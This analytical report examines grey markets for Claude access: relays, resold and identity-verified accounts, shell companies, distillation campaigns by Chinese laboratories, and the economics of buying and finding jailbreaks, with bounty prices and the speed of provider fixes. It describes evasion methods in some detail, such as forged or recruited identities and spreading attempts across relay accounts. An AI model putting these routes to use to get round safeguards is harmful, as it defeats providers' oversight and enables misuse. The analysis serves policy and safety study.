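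Stricter enforcement seems to have moved many Claude users in China from managing their own accounts to paying a middleman. According to WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* (2026), people in China can generally keep a ChatGPT account going with a foreign phone number, a foreign payment method and software that hides their location. Claude users who take the same precautions often report that Anthropic suspended them without warning. WIRED says this has contributed to a trade in accounts and relays, which offer professional users steadier access. The comparison with ChatGPT is imperfect, because relays sell access to it too and many customers come for the discount.

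### The ownership rule of September 2025

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) acknowledged that Chinese firms had kept using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic therefore barred any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in an unsupported region. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, mentioned a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore that helped their parents acquire American technology.

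TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put Anthropic's possible revenue loss from the rule in the hundreds of millions. If that estimate was about right, the rule removed a lot of business that Anthropic could see and bill, since a subsidiary that buys Claude under its own name is easy to cut off.

Concealed owners are harder to find. In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) say that Alibaba, which The Decoder had named as one of the companies the rule might affect, was distilling Claude models in late 2025. Resellers also began to sign contracts through shell companies, according to IANS. Nobody has counted how many of the barred subsidiaries gave up Claude and how many went to a reseller.

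### Account bans and the February 2026 disclosure

Anthropic's disclosure of February 2026, which reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges, also describes what happens after a ban. The resellers that served the three accused laboratories ran large networks of accounts across Anthropic's own service and other companies' clouds. "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place," Anthropic wrote. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

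MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, so it evidently still had enough accounts despite any bans Anthropic had imposed by then.

Slight evidence suggests that enforcement later made accounts less productive. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges came from "hundreds" of accounts, or at least 3,400 each. When Anthropic separately accused Moonshot of passing its users' questions to Claude, it counted about 300,000 exchanges through 5,380 accounts, or about 56 each. Moonshot may have spread its requests across more accounts to avoid detection, which would mean buying many more accounts for the same work. But the second count covers only ten days, the first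 covers an unstated and probably much longer period, and the two operations had different purposes.

Anthropic responded to the campaigns by improving detection, sharing its findings with other AI companies, and starting work to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation. It also tightened verification for education, security research and start-up accounts, which it said fraudsters exploited most. Start-up credits are among the cheapest sources of resold access, so tighter verification should have raised resellers' costs, but nobody can confirm that without data on prices over time.

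None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. The disclosure didn't end distillation, since Anthropic later attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, more than nine times the total in the February disclosure. This doesn't prove that distillation grew, because Alibaba wasn't one of the three companies accused in February and Anthropic may have got better at finding this traffic.

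Qian writes that a reseller can set up a new relay within hours of a ban, but she is describing how the trade works in general and doesn't report timings. A reseller's profit depends more on how long each account lasts than on how quickly it can be replaced, and the only evidence on how long accounts last is anecdotal. One Russian subscriber paid $200 a month for more than a year before Anthropic banned the account, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). Resellers' accounts are presumably banned sooner, because an account shared by twenty strangers is much easier to spot than one used by a single person.

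### Passports and selfies

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a passport or other government photo ID and a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the user must have the physical document in hand, since scans and photocopies don't count. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic asks for the check in "a few use cases", for instance when someone tries to use certain features or during routine platform checks. According to *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, OpenAI also asks for ID occasionally and makes no exceptions.

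The check initially left a large gap. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that the policy covered Free, Pro and Max accounts but exempted Team, Enterprise and API customers. A reseller with a business contract, perhaps signed through a shell company, would never have faced it. Anthropic has since added a business check, which asks for an organisation's legal name, address and registration number as well as someone's ID. The help page once said people could take the selfie with a computer's webcam, but now mentions only a phone. Anthropic gives no reason for the change, but a fraudster can feed a fake video into a computer more easily than into a phone.

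Passing the identity check shows that a real person with a real document was holding the phone, but not where that person lives or who will use the account the next day. Anthropic accepts documents from most countries, so a stranger's genuine passport may work as well as the customer's own.

Qian describes two ways sellers can get accounts through identity checks. They can use AI to forge a document and a matching face, or send agents to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people who will do the check themselves. She bases her account of the recruiting on informal conversations and desk research. The nearest documented case involves Worldcoin, a project that registers people by scanning their irises. Scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for less than $30. Lenhard, the engineer who mapped the relay trade, also lists suppliers who get accounts through identity checks. Neither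 gives a price for a verified Claude account. Purchased identities are a credible part of this market, but nobody has measured them yet.

At average prices for British and American codes, phone checks for a network of 20,000 accounts would cost roughly $2,000 to $5,200. At the Worldcoin price of $30 each, 20,000 identities would cost roughly $600,000, or $30,000 if Anthropic asked only one account in twenty for ID.

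Even a universal identity check would affect some suppliers far more than others. Nobody would pay $30 for an identity to collect a $5 free credit, but a reseller who shares out $200 Max plans could easily absorb the expense. In the earlier example, a seller who took in $1,000 a month and needed two accounts made $600, and buying two identities would reduce that to $540. Identity checks should therefore push resellers away from free trials and towards fewer, longer-lived, paid accounts.

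Bans and identity checks did not close off access. WIRED reported that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, people in China immediately filled social media with their impressions of it. According to the agencies' advisory, Moonshot extracted significant amounts of data from Fable 5 to train its own Kimi K3 model. After the checks began, Qian found relays selling a dollar of usage for about 1 yuan, but there is no comparable figure from before April.

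### Did each control create its own evasion trade?

Qian argues that every layer of control has produced a matching layer of evasion. There is a trade in evading each control, though the evidence is much better for some of these trades than for others.

| Control | What sellers offer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Country block | Relays and software that hides location | Strong; researchers have counted the relays |
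| Phone check | Verification codes | Strong; daily prices exist |
| Card and billing check | Virtual payment cards | Good; several descriptions, few prices |
| Ownership rule | Shell companies | Thin; press reports that draw on one another |
| Account bans | Pools of replacement accounts | Strong; Anthropic found a network of more than 20,000 |
| Identity check | Forged or purchased identities | Thin; no documented price for Claude |

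"Produced" overstates the controls' effect in several rows. Merchants were selling phone verification codes a decade before Claude required them, and China's internet censorship had already created a market for software that hides location. AI companies gave these suppliers new customers. The account pools are the best example of a trade shaped by a control, because a reseller would have little need to hold thousands of accounts if Anthropic never banned any.

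Tom's Hardware went further, reporting that, according to Qian's research, the controls had generated evasion markets instead of reducing unauthorised access. Qian didn't measure access. She claims that blocking rarely stops determined users and makes access more expensive, so it could still stop users who are less determined.

Suppose 100 people in a blocked country want Claude. Before enforcement, all of them use it through a disguised connection, without a reseller. Anthropic then starts banning accounts, 40 people give up, and 60 pay a reseller. A reporter who looks for resellers will find a new market, although unauthorised use has fallen by 40 percent. The real drop could be larger or smaller, and we can't work it out by counting resellers.

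Bans can also harm customers who find a relay charging a tenth of the official price. These customers may get a weaker model and an inflated bill, and a copy of their source code may end up on a stranger's server. Low relay prices therefore don't show that enforcement has no effect.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

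Anthropic had been checking passports for two months, but only for some users. Because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), it shut off both models for everyone.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, not about resale. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic objected that weaker models could find the same flaws. It then trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the government's decision to Anthropic's security commitments, including promises to let officials test important new models before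 release and to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks.

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, so honest relays could not sell it. This is the only control that certainly stopped the resale of a model, and it did so by stopping all legitimate sales too. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so relays could keep selling those, and a dishonest relay could have labelled them Fable 5. Nobody seems to have recorded what relays charged during those 19 days.

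A lasting order would probably have enlarged the resale market. Demand for forbidden access now comes mainly from a few countries. A ban on foreign nationals would have extended it to almost everyone outside the United States and to millions of foreigners living in the country. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would make a recruit with a Kenyan passport useless to a reseller, who would have to find willing Americans and presumably pay them more than $30.

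### The September advisory

In their September 2026 advisory, the American government agencies backed what Anthropic had been saying. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They mentioned relays by their Chinese name, transfer stations, and said the companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers.

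Some of its dates are imprecise. It places DeepSeek's campaign between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list of models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. If the list is right, DeepSeek still had access after the ownership rule.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that AI companies look for unusual behaviour, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance. They also recommend that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the data is worth less, and share what they find with cloud providers and with companies that route requests to many models.

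Sharing is probably the most useful of these against resellers. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies' systems switch automatically to another route when one is blocked, so a ban by a single provider achieves little. The booter seizures are a rough parallel, since acting against many sites at once reduced attacks for longer than seizing one. Altering answers is riskier because resellers can mix distillation with ordinary requests, as the network with 20,000 accounts did. A provider that degraded its answers would also mislead programmers and students who did not know whose account they were using. The laboratories also test the quality of the answers they receive, in part to detect this kind of defence.

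The advisory contains a warning and three recommendations, which the companies would have to carry out themselves. There are no figures yet on whether distillation fell after September.

Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, objects that Washington calls it fair use when American laboratories train on the world's writing but a malicious attack when Chinese laboratories train on American models' outputs. This objection is stronger against complaints about distillation than against action on resale, because a reseller breaks the provider's rules whatever the customer does with the answers.

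### Pursue the resellers or admit their customers

In November 2026 Dagher, Xiao and Feldman argued in Lawfare that the resellers are breaking the law and that the US government has the tools to pursue them. The resellers are easy to find because they advertise on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram. Investigators could make test purchases as easily as researchers bought fake Twitter accounts and counterfeit medicines.

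Acting on what the purchases reveal would be harder. The campaign against counterfeit software worked because Visa could put pressure on a seller's bank, but American complainants have no similar leverage over WeChat or Alipay. The Chinese government could shut the resellers down quickly. Qian explains that relays are illegal under Chinese rules requiring AI services to register and pass a security assessment, and that running one becomes riskier as it grows. But the authorities mostly leave relays alone, and Qian thinks the government currently has little desire to stop Chinese developers from using American models.

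Outside China, prosecutors and civil courts could reach the shell companies in the United States, which have registered addresses and sign contracts with Anthropic or Amazon. They may also be able to reach the card merchants and the brokers of start-up credits. If large business contracts are becoming the main source of supply, as IANS's account implies, there may be few enough of them for prosecutions to disrupt the trade. But if most access still comes from thousands of small accounts, prosecutors would have the same problem Twitter had in 2013, when merchants just registered more.

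Qian, who takes the opposing view, argues that blocking access creates a profitable business for anyone who can restore it and hides users from the provider. When a request arrives through a relay, Anthropic sees the relay's address and an account that may belong to a recruit in another country, so suspending the account doesn't remove the person who misused it. Someone planning an attack could also split a dangerous project into harmless-looking pieces and send them through different accounts. The people who sell their faces suffer too, because criminals can reuse a stolen or purchased identity to open bank accounts in their names.

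Her argument about visibility is sound but overstated. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's requests to specific researchers at the company and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, despite layers of fraudulent accounts. Providers can recognise the patterns that bulk querying leaves, but someone who asks a single dangerous question leaves hardly any. A relay probably does hide that person, though the model's own refusals still apply.

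Opening Claude to China would let Anthropic see many ordinary users again, though not those who use relays for the discount. It also wouldn't address Anthropic's stated reason for the ban, that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services.

### What Anthropic earns from customers it later bans

The Russian business newspaper Vedomosti estimated in November 2026 that grey-market buyers had brought Anthropic as much as $2.3 billion, in *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026). The estimate goes back to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October as part of its plan to sell shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that customers who broke the company's rules accounted for an estimated 5 to 7 percent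 of revenue in the first nine months of the year. As Lenta.ru explains, Vedomosti applied those percentages to Anthropic's total revenue for the period:

5% × $33.24 billion = $1.66 billion

7% × $33.24 billion = $2.33 billion

The arithmetic is right, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), the 5 to 7 percent covers all customers whom Anthropic identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. The signs of abuse that Anthropic looks for include unauthorised resale and use from China, Russia or Iran. The figure is too broad to measure the grey market because it would also include, for example, an American customer banned for writing malware. It also leaves out every reseller Anthropic has failed to notice, so the grey market's true share of revenue could be higher or lower.

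Anthropic counts these customers' payments as revenue until it restricts the customers, and says that finding and investigating them takes time. A slow investigation is therefore more profitable than a fast one, at least in the short run. The company has also told investors that stricter enforcement could hold back its growth. A county that is suing Meta makes a similar accusation about scam adverts.

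The incentive is weaker than $2.3 billion suggests because revenue isn't profit. A shell company that pays full price for API access is a good customer until someone discovers who owns it. But twenty strangers who share a $200 plan and use up the whole allowance may cost Anthropic more than they pay, and a merchant who collects free credits brings in nothing, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to ban both quickly. Distillation also helps Anthropic's competitors, which should make Anthropic less tolerant of resellers who serve Chinese laboratories, however well they pay.

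Anthropic's financial accounts won't easily show whether enforcement has become stricter. EconoTimes reported that new prices and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Experts cited by Lenta.ru thought Anthropic had probably tightened its checks to prepare for selling shares. The timing fits, because a wave of bans in Russia began less than four weeks before the filing, but it also fits a response to the agencies' September advisory.

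### Russian buyers and the market for replacements

Russians began to report the bans on 1 October. Anthropic's letters cited suspicious signals that pointed to a breach of its rules, according to The Moscow Times. Roman Maresov, head of e-commerce at the Russian technology company Yandex, was among those banned and published his letter. Vedomosti's *Около 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с ограничениями* (2026) reported that about 90 percent of active Claude users in Russia may have faced restrictions by the end of November. That estimate doesn't measure how many of them returned with another account.

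Vedomosti describes a market of middlemen who constantly look for replacements for blocked accounts. Lenta.ru, citing the newspaper's earlier reporting, puts spending on foreign AI models through Chinese relays at 100 to 150 million roubles a month (between $1 million and $2 million). The revenue that Vedomosti attributed to grey-market buyers comes to at least $185 million a month. The two figures measure different things, but on this evidence Russians who buy through relays account for only a small share of the total.

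For these customers, a ban means getting less time for the same fee. Suppose a middleman charges $60 to set up an account. That adds $5 a month to the cost of using Claude if the account lasts a year, but $40 a month if it lasts six weeks. Anthropic can therefore raise the price of access without stopping any sellers, and the sellers earn more from each customer who keeps buying new accounts.

Frequent bans also make fraud easier. Someone who has just lost a tool they use for work wants a new account that day, can't check it before paying, and can hardly complain to Anthropic if it is fake. Izvestia warned about fake Claude accounts six weeks after the bans began. If a third of the accounts on sale are fake, buyers paying $60 per account spend an average of $90 for each one that works. A better appeal process would help people who lose Instagram accounts by mistake, but it wouldn't help Russian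 Claude users, because Anthropic's rules exclude them.

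## How a jailbreak differs from a fake account as a product

Most of what resellers offer Claude users would be familiar to someone who sold Twitter accounts in 2013. An account or a verification code serves one customer, eventually stops working, and costs money to replace. A jailbreak, however, is information, so a thousand people can use it at once and copying it costs nothing.

Someone who buys a jailbreak can resell it, post it on a forum or report it to the provider for a reward, so the seller has to assume that the first sale may be the last. Even the first sale is difficult, because the buyer wants proof that the jailbreak works. The most convincing proof is the prompt itself, but a buyer who has seen it has no reason to pay.

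Enforcement also affects the two products differently. Twitter's purge destroyed the merchants' stock but left their tools, so they were soon selling again. When a provider fixes a jailbreak, every copy stops working, including those customers have already paid for. The seller then has to find a new jailbreak, though a single discovery can supply the whole market.

People who use jailbreaks still need accounts, and providers ban those accounts. The history of fake-account sellers is therefore a reasonable guide to that part of the trade, but a poor guide to the jailbreaks themselves.

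### Subscriptions, secrecy and free sharing

A seller can keep control of a jailbreak by selling only its output, as many sellers of criminal chatbots do. If the AI provider blocks that jailbreak, the seller can switch to another. A subscription suits this arrangement because the customer is paying the seller to keep the service working.

A seller could also offer the jailbreak itself to very few people at a high price. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) judges it unlikely that someone planning a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack would buy one on the black market. The seller would have to find the jailbreak well before the people who claim rewards or post their discoveries, and sell it only to customers who would keep quiet. The attacker would have to be one of those customers and accept the extra risk of detection from buying it. However,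 an attacker who hired an expert to find a jailbreak would meet several of these conditions at once, so the combination may be more likely than it seems.

Many people give their jailbreaks away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X because the reward programmes would require them to stay silent indefinitely. Others want to build a reputation, as did the forum member who gave away a tutorial before he had a hacking product of his own.

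Software vulnerabilities are the closest older parallel, since an exploit also loses value once the vendor fixes the flaw, yet exploits can sell for a lot. Emails leaked in 2015 showed that the Italian spyware company Hacking Team had paid $45,000 for an exploit for Adobe's Flash software. It paid in instalments, which let a buyer stop paying if the vendor fixes the flaw early. In 2019 the broker Zerodium advertised up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, the 2017 study of a criminal exploit market, found prices there similar to or higher than those in legitimate reward programmes.

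A jailbreak should usually sell for less than an exploit of similar power. Many people are slow to install software updates, so an exploit can keep working on their machines for months after the vendor fixes the flaw. An AI provider's fix reaches all its users at once. An exploit also runs on the victim's computer, where the vendor can't see it, while every use of a jailbreak passes through the provider's servers.

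### What a buyer would pay

A simple model gives the most that a sensible buyer would pay:

maximum price = p × (V − A) − C

V is the value of the task with a working jailbreak, A is the value the buyer could get from the best free alternative, and p is the chance that the jailbreak works for as long as the buyer needs it. C is the expected loss from getting caught, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the resulting loss.

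Suppose a fraudster wants phishing emails that would bring in $1,000, and an uncensored model on his own computer could write emails that would bring in $950. The jailbreak has a 50 percent chance of working and the expected cost of getting caught is $5:

0.5 × ($1,000 − $950) − $5 = $20

A free jailbreak from a forum would push even this towards zero.

Now suppose a gang wants to find an unknown flaw in a bank's software, which only a restricted frontier model can do. Success would be worth $100,000, while the best free model would produce something worth $5,000. The jailbreak has only a 30 percent chance of working, and the gang faces a 10 percent chance of losing $50,000:

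0.3 × ($100,000 − $5,000) − $5,000 = $23,500

The second price is more than a thousand times the first, even though the jailbreak is less reliable and the risk is greater. Nearly all the difference comes from the lack of a good free alternative.

The length of the task also matters. If the provider has a 10 percent chance of fixing a jailbreak on any given day, a buyer who needs it for one day has a 90 percent chance of finishing, while one who needs it for three weeks has an 11 percent chance.

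Anthropic's severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks uses a similar comparison. Anthropic scores "capability gain", meaning how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available, and a jailbreak that scores zero gets the lowest rating whatever else it does. One hypothetical example is a model jailbroken to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

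By this standard, the jailbreak behind the Fable 5 shutdown had little market value. It produced one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic found that all eight of the other models it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was eager to get Fable 5 back on sale, so it had an interest in that result.

### How good the free alternative is

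The best free alternative is often a downloadable model with its refusals removed. The gap between downloadable models and the best commercial ones depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average gap in general ability at four months for the first part of 2026. In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October, when the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was the best downloadable model.

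These estimates may understate the gap for some buyers. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public questions. If so, someone with an unusual task would notice a bigger gap. The best downloadable models also need expensive hardware.

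If the gap is about six months, a jailbreak is worth buying for the gang in the second example only during that time. After that, a free model can do the same job, A rises to nearly $100,000, and the jailbreak's price falls sharply even if the provider never fixes it. By then, demand for expensive jailbreaks will have moved to a newer frontier model, so anyone who finds a jailbreak has to sell it quickly.

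The alternative may also be another company's commercial model. Nobody would pay much to get past one company's strong safeguards if a rival's equally capable model had weak ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that used combinations of simple, public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests.

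Such gaps between companies are likely to continue, because more capable models don't automatically have better safeguards. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks (Davies, 2025, *State of Jailbreaks*).

### What AI companies pay for jailbreaks

Bounty programmes, in which a company rewards people who report flaws, provide the only clear prices for jailbreaks. The table shows the highest rewards for a universal jailbreak.

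| Date | Company | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic | $15,000 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | $25,000 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI (GPT-5) | $25,000 |
| 2026 | Anthropic | $35,000 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6) | $50,000 |

The Anthropic figures come from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The OpenAI figures come from *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2025) and the announcement of the doubled reward (OpenAI, 2026). The programmes mostly concern biological and other weapons of mass destruction.

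Rewards have more than tripled in two years, perhaps because jailbreaks have become harder to find or because companies are more worried about what a jailbroken model could do. The increase is only weak evidence about black-market prices. In its 2025 report, Anthropic said that it would look for universal jailbreaks on sale and might raise its rewards if those jailbreaks were worth more than it paid, but it didn't report finding any.

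Anthropic calculated that a skilled person who found a jailbreak in 50 hours and earned the top reward, then $26,000, would make $520 an hour, but only winners earn that much. The 50 hours come from a public challenge in early 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that it had 339 participants. Four teams shared $55,000, so the average participant earned $162. Only one of the four passed every level with a truly universal jailbreak, so finding one probably takes more than 50 hours. In an earlier test, invited experts spent over 3,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak.

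A bounty competes with the black market only if the finder can claim it. Both companies' programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks require an application and a promise of confidentiality. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety programme, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude them too. Google says such programmes are unsuitable for jailbreaks, which take long-term work to fix. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

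The gap is widest for cybersecurity, where criminals have the most obvious use for a jailbreak. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is open to anyone and lets finders publish after coordinating the timing, but it pays nothing. If the gang in the second example would pay $23,500, an unscrupulous finder would give up that much by reporting the jailbreak. Selling it to three gangs at that price would bring in $70,500, more than any reward in the table, though each extra customer makes a leak more likely.

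### How long it takes to find one

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in December 2025 that the later of two models released six months apart took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. Davies, who works there, gives the times as 10 minutes and seven hours. The improvement was uneven, since getting help with biological misuse took about five hours but getting other harmful content took 10 minutes. The institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

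Results from 2026 don't show a further rise on that scale. The institute's experts needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on GPT-5.5, according to Digital Today. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including when the model worked through a task in several steps. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely in July. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's published results, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours.

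The times are not a consistent series, because the tests covered different kinds of request and the institute's testers had extensive inside access to GPT-5.6. Ordinary attackers lack that access and would probably need longer.

OpenAI has also automated the search for universal jailbreaks, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to look for them in GPT-5.6. Even at a dollar an hour, that would cost 14 times OpenAI's highest reward. Its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by almost four-fifths. These tests measure how well a model resists a set of known attacks, not how long an expert would need to invent a new one.

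Making a jailbreak harder to find raises its price less than a similar increase in the cost of a fake account would, because many customers can share one jailbreak. Suppose an expert's time is worth $200 an hour. A jailbreak that takes 10 minutes to find costs $33, and one that takes seven hours costs $1,400. If a thousand customers share each one, the cost per customer rises from about 3 cents to $1.40. A 40-fold increase in the cost of every account would soon put an account merchant out of business, but a jailbreak seller may barely need to change the subscription price. The extra effort matters most if the seller has few customers, or if the provider fixes each jailbreak so quickly that the seller has to keep finding new ones.

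### What the provider can do

An AI provider receives every request to its own service, so it can check whether a jailbreak did what its author claims. When a researcher published a supposed jailbreak of Fable 5 within days of its release, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic looked at his examples and concluded that some hadn't come from Fable 5. Anthropic, which was judging its own product, said the rest contained only public information and that a wider review of recent use found no sign of anyone getting dangerous material. A software company usually can't make such a check because it doesn't see what happens on its customers' computers.

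The provider can also learn from each attack. Anthropic tested this with about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to get past its filters. It divided them by date, had a model write variations on the earlier half, and trained a new filter on the results. The success rate of the later prompts fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, though deployment could take days. False alarms also increased. On one set of difficult biology questions, the share wrongly blocked rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent.

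If attempts are independent, someone who makes 20 attempts at an 11 percent success rate has a 90 percent chance of at least one success. With the new filter, which lowers the success rate to 0.53 percent, that chance is 10 percent, and reaching 90 percent would take about 430 attempts. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they would need fewer, but hundreds of blocked requests from one account should be easy to notice.

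Some jailbreaks are harder to fix than this. Anthropic says it can often respond within one to ten days, but that an attack that exposes a basic weakness may take weeks or months. It expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak for weapons requests to be available on at most 10 to 20% of days. As a last resort, a provider can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

Successful jailbreaks may also produce worse answers. In the 2025 challenge, the jailbroken answers contained about 70 percent as much of the expected detail as answers from a model without safeguards, though they scored higher on one of the eight questions. Part of the gap exists because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, whereas a criminal could keep trying for a better one.

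### When one success is enough

A spammer needs thousands of accounts, so a platform can ruin the business by removing 90 percent of them, even if many stay in use. A filter that blocks 99 percent of jailbreak attempts may not be enough to stop someone who wants a single dangerous answer, because that person needs to succeed only once.

Whether one answer is enough depends on the task. In arguing for its safeguards, Anthropic assumes that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon, which gives the company time to notice and respond, but it acknowledges that such a person might get a useful plan in one short session. The assumption also looks weaker for cybersecurity, because models can now carry out long tasks by themselves and one accepted request may set off hours of work.

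Relays weaken the provider's best advantage. The provider still sees the requests, but a relay can spread 430 attempts across dozens of accounts and mix them with programmers' ordinary questions. OpenAI applies stricter safeguards to accounts it considers higher risk, but this works less well if a risky customer's requests come through someone else's account. A filter that judges each request by its content still works.

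### Approved accounts

AI companies increasingly offer vetted organisations less restricted versions of their models. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 were the same underlying model, but Mythos allowed more sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology, and in September 2026 only selected American organisations could use it. OpenAI offers vetted security researchers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer risky requests.

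These programmes should reduce demand for jailbreaks, because a security company that can get approval has no reason to pay a criminal for a way round the safeguards. The remaining buyers are people who can't get approval, some because they have bad intentions and others because they work for a small firm or live in an ineligible country.

But an approved account is itself worth stealing, and as a product it is more like a hijacked email account than a jailbreak. Only a limited number exist, merchants can't register them in bulk, each belongs to a known organisation, and the provider can close one without retraining the model. The thief gets the model's full ability and needs no jailbreak for anything the account already permits. If the gang in the second example could get into an approved account, p might rise from 30 to 80 percent, and the most it would pay would rise from $23,500 to $71,000.

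Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported in April that members of a private online forum got into Mythos Preview without approval on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group used information hackers had taken from the AI training company Mercor to guess where to find the model. The group had kept using the model, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

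The members seem to have shared this access among themselves, and neither report mentions a sale. Adverts for resold Claude access also suggest that this kind of access isn't being sold. The Hacker News (2026) lists four models offered by the relay that ran on Amazon's bonus credits, all ordinary Claude models available to any customer. Kirk found criminals openly selling stolen login tokens for AI services, and software to check whether they still work, but didn't report any tokens from approved organisations.

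Approved accounts may be on sale where researchers can't see them. Anyone with Mythos access to sell would be foolish to advertise it, since Anthropic pays outside firms to watch criminal markets for keys leaked from organisations with exemptions. Selling privately to one trusted buyer would be safer, and Herley and Florêncio thought serious criminals sold stolen cards that way. Openly advertised Mythos access is more likely to be a fraud, or a relay that sends the customer's requests to a cheaper model.

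Supply could also grow by accident. People who steal cloud credentials often don't know in advance which AI models the victim can use, and as companies approve more organisations, more of those victims will have access to restricted models. Each approved organisation also adds employees and contractors who could be careless or take bribes, as some Meta workers allegedly did.
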